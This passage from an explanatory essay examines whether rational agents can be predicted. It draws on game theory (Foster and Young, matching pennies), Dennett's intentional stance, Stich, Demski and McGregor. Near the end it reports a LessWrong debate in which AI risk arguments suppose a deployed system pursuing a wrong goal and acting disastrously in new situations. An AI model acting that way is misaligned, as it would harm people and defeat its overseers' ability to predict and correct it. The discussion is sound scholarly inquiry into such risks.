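The same paper finds that a model keeps the same level throughout a repeated game, and that the level depends more on the general type of game than on its details. If so, an opponent who can work out a model's level from the first round has a good chance of predicting later rounds, perhaps even if she could not have predicted the first.

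People's beliefs about the models could also change the best answer. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* finds that people expect language models to play rationally. Suppose five people all choose 36 and five models choose 0. The average is 18 and the target is 12, so the models beat the people. But a person who foresaw this and switched to 12 would beat everyone. If all the people made the same switch, the target would fall to 4 and the models would win again.

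### Why perfectly rational players may fail to predict each other

In the cases so far, prediction failed because one player reasoned further than the other. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that it can also fail between two perfectly rational players.

Foster and Young use the game of matching pennies as an example. Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Neither can predict which side the other will show, but each can correctly predict the probabilities, which is all that Foster and Young require of a good prediction.

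They then replace the dollar with different prizes for different results, such as an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. Each player knows how much they like each prize, but not how much the other player does. The two play once a day, their tastes never change, and each can learn about the other only by watching what the other plays.

The argument is simplest if both players care only about today's round:

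1. Suppose A's forecast makes heads even slightly better for him than tails. Since he is perfectly rational, he will certainly play heads.
2. If B predicts well, she foresees this and plays tails.
3. If A also predicts well, he foresees her tails and plays tails himself, which contradicts the first step.
4. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random, and a perfectly rational player does this only when both options are worth exactly the same.

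The last condition is almost impossible to meet. Suppose B values winning with tails at 3, winning with heads at 2 and losing at 0. She is indifferent only if she thinks A will play heads with probability exactly 0.4. If she puts that probability at 0.41, tails has an expected value of 0.41 × 3 = 1.23 and heads 0.59 × 2 = 1.18, so she will certainly play tails.

B bases her forecast on her initial beliefs and the rounds so far. On any given day, only finitely many histories are possible, so she can have only finitely many forecasts. But the values she places on the prizes could be any numbers within some range, so the probability that they make her exactly indifferent between her options under one of those forecasts is zero.

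The full theorem also covers players who care about the future, and who might give up a round to learn something or to mislead the other. It assumes that the game is close to one in which each player's gain is the other's loss, and that the players' private values are set at random before the first round. If both players predicted well, neither could expect to do much better than break even. But if A were almost certain to play heads tomorrow, B could win that round and then toss a coin every day after that, which would leave her clearly ahead. So both would have to keep choosing at random, which again requires them to be exactly indifferent between their options, and the probability of that is zero. Foster and Young conclude that at least one player will never learn to predict the other.

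Neither player reasons better than the other, and more intelligence would not help, because the theorem applies to every way of learning from an opponent's actions. In Yampolskiy's argument, the predictor fails because she can't do the agent's reasoning. Here, both players can do all the reasoning required, but they don't know each other's tastes, and acting on a forecast can make it false.

The theorem doesn't rule out all prediction. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims only that forecasts are badly wrong some positive fraction of the time, which could be small. The proof also depends on perfect rationality, so it doesn't cover a player who will toss a coin whenever two options are nearly equal. And an observer who isn't playing may still notice regularities. For example, if both players always respond to how often the other has played heads, their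 long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. The observer can then roughly predict how often each side will come up, though the players never learn to predict the next round.

### Playing safe without a prediction

In matching pennies with a fixed prize, a player doesn't need to predict anything to avoid losing on average. She can toss her coin and show whatever comes up. If her opponent plays heads with probability q, her coin matches his with probability

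½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

whatever q is. The opponent may be able to follow one step of reasoning or a million, but nothing he works out about her will help him, as long as he can't see or influence the coin. If she makes up the sequence in her head, a good opponent may find a pattern in it.

If she plays safe by flipping a coin, she wins only half the rounds on average, even against someone who always plays heads. She could beat him every round by predicting his choice.

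Choosing heads and tails equally often is not always the safest strategy. Suppose a predictor and her opponent each choose heads or tails. She wins $3 if both choose heads and $1 if both choose tails, and loses $2 if they differ. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, an opponent who always plays tails wins an average of 50 cents a round from her. To find the safest strategy, let x be her probability of playing heads. She expects 5x − 2 dollars if her opponent plays heads and 1 − 3x if he plays tails. These are equal when x = 3/8, where both are −1/8. Playing heads three-eighths of the time therefore limits her average loss to 12.5 cents a round against any opponent, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

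She could calculate this because the game has only four outcomes and she knew what each was worth. Nobody has been able to calculate a safe strategy for chess, and a player who instead chose at random among the legal moves would lose to almost anyone.

In other games, the safe strategy is easy to find but doesn't achieve much. A player in Alaoui and Penta's game can guarantee herself 20 tokens by naming 20, but then she cannot win the bonus for naming one less than her opponent. In the guessing game with many players, no number guarantees a share of the prize, so a player has to form some view of what the others will do.

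## Whether an agent with unpredictable moves still counts as an intentional system

Dennett calls something an intentional system if its behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and he holds that having beliefs and goals consists in nothing more than this. Even a thermostat just about qualifies, since anyone can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is too cold.

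This definition seems to give the wrong answer for very good reasoners. A beginner playing Deep Blue will mispredict most of its moves, but she can predict a thermostat almost perfectly. By this definition, Deep Blue is a worse example of an intentional system than the thermostat, and a program that kept improving might stop counting as one. Yet people think of Deep Blue as an agent largely because it is so good at finding ways to win.

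Dennett's original 1971 definition was looser, covering any system whose behavior people can "at least sometimes" explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Deep Blue easily meets this condition. The beginner can predict its forced moves, and commentators can often explain moves that none of them foresaw.

A loose definition of an intentional system may let in everything. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. If it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. He excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, and he had made up the belief and desire to fit. The intentional stance has to give the observer predictions she could not easily have made without it.

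### Predictable by whom

In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. Taken literally, this means Deep Blue could be an intentional system for Kasparov but not for a beginner. Ten years later, Dennett discouraged this reading. He thought it would be intolerable if something could be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

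His main argument for this is a reply to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians far more intelligent than people. The Martians can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of subatomic particles, so they don't need to ascribe beliefs to anyone. Nozick's example suggests that people are believers only to observers who are not clever enough to predict them without ascribing beliefs.

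Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he or someone else could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a pattern that anyone can see from the intentional stance.

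He then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating the car's whole journey, including how it will brake at a junction to avoid a collision.

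The human's prediction is simpler than the Martian's and doesn't require knowing the route, much as Yudkowsky could expect to reach the airport without knowing the streets. Dennett therefore considers the stance's neutrality about detail a strength. But the example does not quite settle the case of Deep Blue, because the Martian can predict every detail but overlooks the goal, and the beginner has the opposite problem. Dennett's reply shows that an agent's beliefs and goals do not disappear when an observer has a better way of predicting it, but it remains to be shown that the same is true when the observer is too weak a reasoner to use them fully.

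A stronger chess player would predict more of Deep Blue's moves from the same goal, so one could judge predictability by what a capable predictor can achieve with the intentional stance. But no human player can now predict the best chess programs' moves well this way, and there would be no capable predictor for an agent that reasoned better than everyone else.

### Patterns that nobody can work out

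In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a test for whether a pattern exists, even if no one has found it. He prints several pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so each picture shows five black bars. He then adds different amounts of random noise.

Listing the colour of every dot in a picture takes 900 bits, but stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions can take fewer. If the noise reverses each dot with a probability of one quarter, an efficient code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions, plus a few for the rule. If the noise reverses half the dots, the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

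He adds that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that are invisible to people. People with different knowledge might also see different patterns. Expert chess players can accurately remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed randomly. Novices find both kinds of position equally hard to remember.

A perfect chess player's moves clearly pass this test. A program that follows every line of play to its end and then works backwards would take only a few pages of code. Together with the opponent's moves and a rule for choosing between equally good moves, that code would determine every move the player makes in thousands of games. The code is far shorter than a list of those moves, so the pattern is real even though no computer could finish running the program.

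But a short description isn't enough to make something an intentional system. Dennett notes that the "random" numbers most computers produce come from a short routine, so they have a pattern too, and nobody would explain them by what the computer wants. The perfect player's moves differ from these numbers because their short description specifies a goal and the best way to reach it.

Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes a more firmly realist test than Dennett's. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern, and the pattern counts as a good fit if a short program could do the interpreting. This test doesn't depend on how well the observer reasons either.

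But Dennett keeps some link to observers. He thinks there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern", because a pattern is by definition something that an observer could in principle recognise. If the pattern only has to be recognisable to some possible observer, an agent too clever for everyone alive can still be an intentional system. People couldn't check most of its choices against the pattern, so they would need some other reason to believe that it is one.

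### Whether coarse predictions are enough

The beginner can check some of them. In the earlier example of a position with 32 legal moves, a careful shortlist reduced the predictor's uncertainty from 5 bits to about 3.3. If every position in a forty-move game were like this, she could record the program's moves in about 130 bits instead of 200. She would also need to describe how she makes her shortlists, but only once, however many games she recorded. By Dennett's test, she has found a real pattern, even though she usually can't predict the next move.

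Dennett expected the intentional stance to give only limited predictions. He remarks that in chess it can usually eliminate only about ninety percent of the legal moves, and that this is why the game is interesting. A critic had objected, with examples from Proust, that prediction is not what matters most about people. Dennett agreed that people are interesting because they are unpredictable, but replied that their unpredictability is interesting only against a background of routine predictability.

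Even when an observer can't predict a strong chess program's exact moves, they can predict that it will get out of check, recapture pieces, and avoid leaving its queen where a pawn can take it for nothing. Each prediction is dull, but there are a great many of them, and they would be hard to make without supposing that the program wants to win. Together they make its behavior "voluminously" predictable, which the single prediction that it will win does not.

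That single prediction can also fail for the same reason the lectern does, because someone can often make it from the program's rating without ascribing a goal. Ascribing a goal helps only where the rating doesn't, as in the variant in which players try to lose their pieces.

Coarse predictions are therefore enough for Deep Blue to count as an intentional system, but they might not be for every better reasoner. Suppose people know only that an agent is very capable and will probably look for energy. That one prediction may be right, but it would fit a forest fire about as well. As people learn what the agent wants and what it can do, they can predict more about it. On Dennett's definition, how clearly something is an intentional system is thus a matter of degree. Intelligence alone would not make this agent an intentional system, and it would be a doubtful case because people know so little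 about its goal.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests another test, under which people may explain behavior by thoughts and wants only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This is meant to exclude thermostats, which presumably do the same thing every time for the same mechanical reason. Deep Blue gives up a pawn in one game, retreats a knight in another and trades queens in a third. These moves may have little in common apart from the aim of winning. An observer can see this after the games even if she predicted none of the moves, so agents that reason better than she does can pass this test more easily than one based on prediction.

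### Agency that fades as the observer learns

An agent too clever to predict is the clearest case of Demski's Vingean agency. The concept has trouble with agents that the observer can predict. If Bob comes to understand the world better than Alice, or to calculate better than she does, he can predict her actions in detail, and she no longer counts as a Vingean agent.

For example, Demski knows how ants find the food in his house, so to him they have very little agency of this kind. He can still take a more naive view and just expect them to find the food, and he usually does because it takes less thought.

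One reader didn't see why any of this was a problem. Someone who sees a helium balloon for the first time can compare the density of helium with that of air and predict that the balloon will rise. With enough computing power, she could get the same answer by adding up the forces from every molecule that hits the balloon. Enough computing power would make every abstraction dispensable in this way, but nobody concludes that the idea of density is flawed.

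Demski replied that he was concerned with the theory of agency. Expected utility theory is in many ways the best-developed account of agents, but he thinks it makes no empirical predictions and has no clear connection to other ideas about what it means to pursue a goal. He suspects this is partly because theorists leave out the observer's uncertainty. They usually assume they can see every choice an agent would make, including choices it will never face, and then look for beliefs and preferences that fit. He compares this to understanding a balloon atom by atom and having a separate concept of temperature, but being unable to connect the two because the connection depends on what an observer doesn't know.

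The reader's point about balloons resembles Dennett's reply to Nozick, and it seems right about beliefs and goals. Alice still wants the cheese even after Bob learns to predict her every step. But Demski defines Vingean agency partly by the observer's ignorance, so it disappears once the observer is no longer ignorant.

Another participant in the discussion connected the two views by arguing that the same system can look like an agent to an observer with little computing power and like a mechanism to one with plenty. This explains why it is sensible for Demski to usually treat ants as agents, though having more computing power wouldn't change the ants themselves.

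### Ideal rationality and human rationality

Whether a better reasoner fits the definition also depends on what Dennett means by "rational", and Stich argues that Dennett wavers between two answers. What Stich calls the hard line says that an intentional system is ideally rational, and that talk of beliefs and desires breaks down when someone falls short of the ideal. Stich finds this hard to accept. Suppose an astronaut miscalculates a setting and sends his craft into a spin. Everyone understands this explanation of the spin, but an ideally rational system could not make the mistake.

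In the soft line, the theorist starts from the ideal and describes each imperfect system by listing the inferences it can make. The best list for a particular person is the one that best predicts what he does. Dennett considered this idea but worried that any limit on permissible mistakes would be arbitrary. He compared such a limit to a chess rule that still counts a game as legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

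Dennett's later answer, as Stich quotes it, is closer to the soft line. Dennett accepts that people learn from experience what others tend to believe and want, rather than deducing what they will do from concepts alone. But he insists that people add this knowledge to a basic framework that concerns what it would be rational to believe and do.

On the hard line, an agent that reasons better than people is a better example of an intentional system than any person is. The puzzle about Deep Blue then arises because the predictor can't calculate what the standard of rationality requires. But as Cherniak argued, no finite agent meets that standard, so strictly speaking there are no intentional systems.

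The soft line gives a more useful answer. A strong chess program has a list of inferences it can make, including some the beginner can't, but she may still learn something about that list. If she has seen the program find every forced checkmate in five moves or fewer, she can predict that it will find the next one, even though she can't tell whether there is one in the current position. She is predicting the program's insights from experience, much as people predict each other's lapses. In Dennett's example of a lapse, someone will forget about his opponent's knight once the queen moves. Dennett regards such predictions as loose generalisations that a more rigorous theory would replace with the design or physical stance.

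Stich rejects both lines because he thinks people measure others against themselves. On his account, to say that a man believes the building is on fire is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say so, and that he would draw similar inferences from it. People can therefore easily make sense of a slip in arithmetic, but they have trouble with some other mistakes. Stich imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says that he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. People would look for a hidden motive before they believed him.

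Stich has in mind people who reason worse than others or very strangely, but the same account could exclude an agent that reasons too well. If the agent drew completely different conclusions from "the building is on fire" than people do, people would have no comfortable way to say what it believed. This would probably affect some beliefs more than others. A grandmaster sees far more consequences of a bishop being on g5 than a beginner does, but they agree on enough of them that both clearly believe the bishop is there.

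Stich also thinks that beliefs are internal states that cause behavior, so predictability isn't enough to show that something has them. Dennett concedes that discovering some people were puppets that Martians controlled by radio would undermine their standing as believers. Stich replies that the puppets would be as predictable as ever, so they should still qualify by Dennett's definition. If Stich is right, whether an agent has beliefs depends on how it works inside, so failing to predict it doesn't show that it has none.

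### A formal version with limited agents

McGregor and colleagues developed a mathematical theory inspired by the intentional stance, and part of it makes the soft line more precise. They describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. To interpret the system as an agent, a theorist attributes to it a picture of its environment and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other behavior would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment.

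McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, a theorist can interpret a stone as believing that it will succeed whatever it does, so that lying still is as good as any other action. If the test is only whether a system has a permissible interpretation, an agent of any intelligence passes, and so does a stone. Their theory leaves open which interpretations are better, but they suspect that limits on reasoning may help to answer this.

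They represent such limits by comparing an agent only with others that have the same limits. An agent with little memory, for instance, may be doing as well as anything with that memory could. Their example is a version of an old problem about an absent-minded driver. In a simple form, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed one. He fails if he always takes the first exit he sees or if he never takes an exit. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit. He then passes the first and takes the second with probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

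This driver is as rational as his memory allows, but he doesn't fit the usual model of an agent that updates its beliefs. After passing the first exit, such an agent would know that the next exit was the right one and would certainly take it, but the driver tosses his coin again. For agents without such limits, McGregor and colleagues prove that a theorist can always ascribe beliefs that change in a broadly Bayesian way as new information arrives.

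The beliefs that let an observer predict an agent may not be ones the agent would recognise. Suppose a woman has to get a message through at least once. She thinks there is a 90% chance that her radio works and a 50% chance that a courier would arrive. She uses the radio first and hears nothing back. She should now send the courier, because if the radio works, she has already succeeded. An observer who considered only which method was more likely to work would expect her to use the radio again. Under the theory, an observer can predict her correctly by ascribing to her the belief that the radio is broken, though she still thinks it probably works.

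In all these cases, the limits belong to the agent. The theorist is assumed to know, or at least have a model of, what the system would do in response to any input, so the theory can describe a program with limited memory but not a beginner's uncertainty about what the program will play. Demski thinks this all-seeing point of view leaves out Vingean agency.

### Whether the predictions would hold in new situations

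An agent may fit the definition of an intentional system in every situation that people have observed and still surprise them in a new one. People discussed this possibility in an exchange about *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that people should ask how well they can predict an AI system, given what they know, by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, rather than whether it really is an agent. On this view, once someone fully understands the system's workings and can predict it better from that knowledge, it stops looking like an agent to her.

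The essay treats Nozick's Martians as evidence that agency is partly relative to the observer, although it also accepts Dennett's claim that the patterns are objective. Dennett used the example mainly to argue that the Martians would be missing something, so the essay makes agency depend more on the observer than he did.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mostly agreed with the essay but thought that this idea of agency could not support arguments about AI risk. Those arguments predict that a system will do something new and disastrous after people deploy it, often on the grounds that it will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" means only that the intentional stance predicts the system well, people still need to explain why the stance would keep doing so. They have never tested it in a situation that involved human extinction. Shah wanted other evidence, such as how the system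 works inside, which tendencies its training favors, or how the behavior of such systems has changed over time.

The essay's author replied that one could also require the ascribed beliefs and goals to predict the system in new situations. Finding such beliefs and goals would mean matching the processes that actually produce the system's behavior, which requires further assumptions about its design and training. The author agreed that the intentional stance alone does not establish the risk, but thought it made clear what else the argument needed.

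This reply is mostly a concession to Shah's point. Under the stricter definition, calling a system an agent does imply that its behavior will stay predictable, but people need the same further evidence before they can call it an agent. A later review of the essay also endorsed Shah's objection.

Dennett had suggested that natural selection could provide such evidence. He imagined visitors to a distant planet who find creatures quite unlike people. If natural selection has shaped the creatures, the visitors can expect them to respond sensibly to the common dangers and opportunities of their environment, and so can start ascribing beliefs and goals to them. The essay likewise suggests that systems under strong selection are more likely to be coherent enough for the stance to work.

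Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do best to avoid every similar berry, even though most are harmless. An observer who saw the animal only where food was plentiful would think it sensibly cautious. If food ran short, she might expect it to try the other berries, but it might starve instead.
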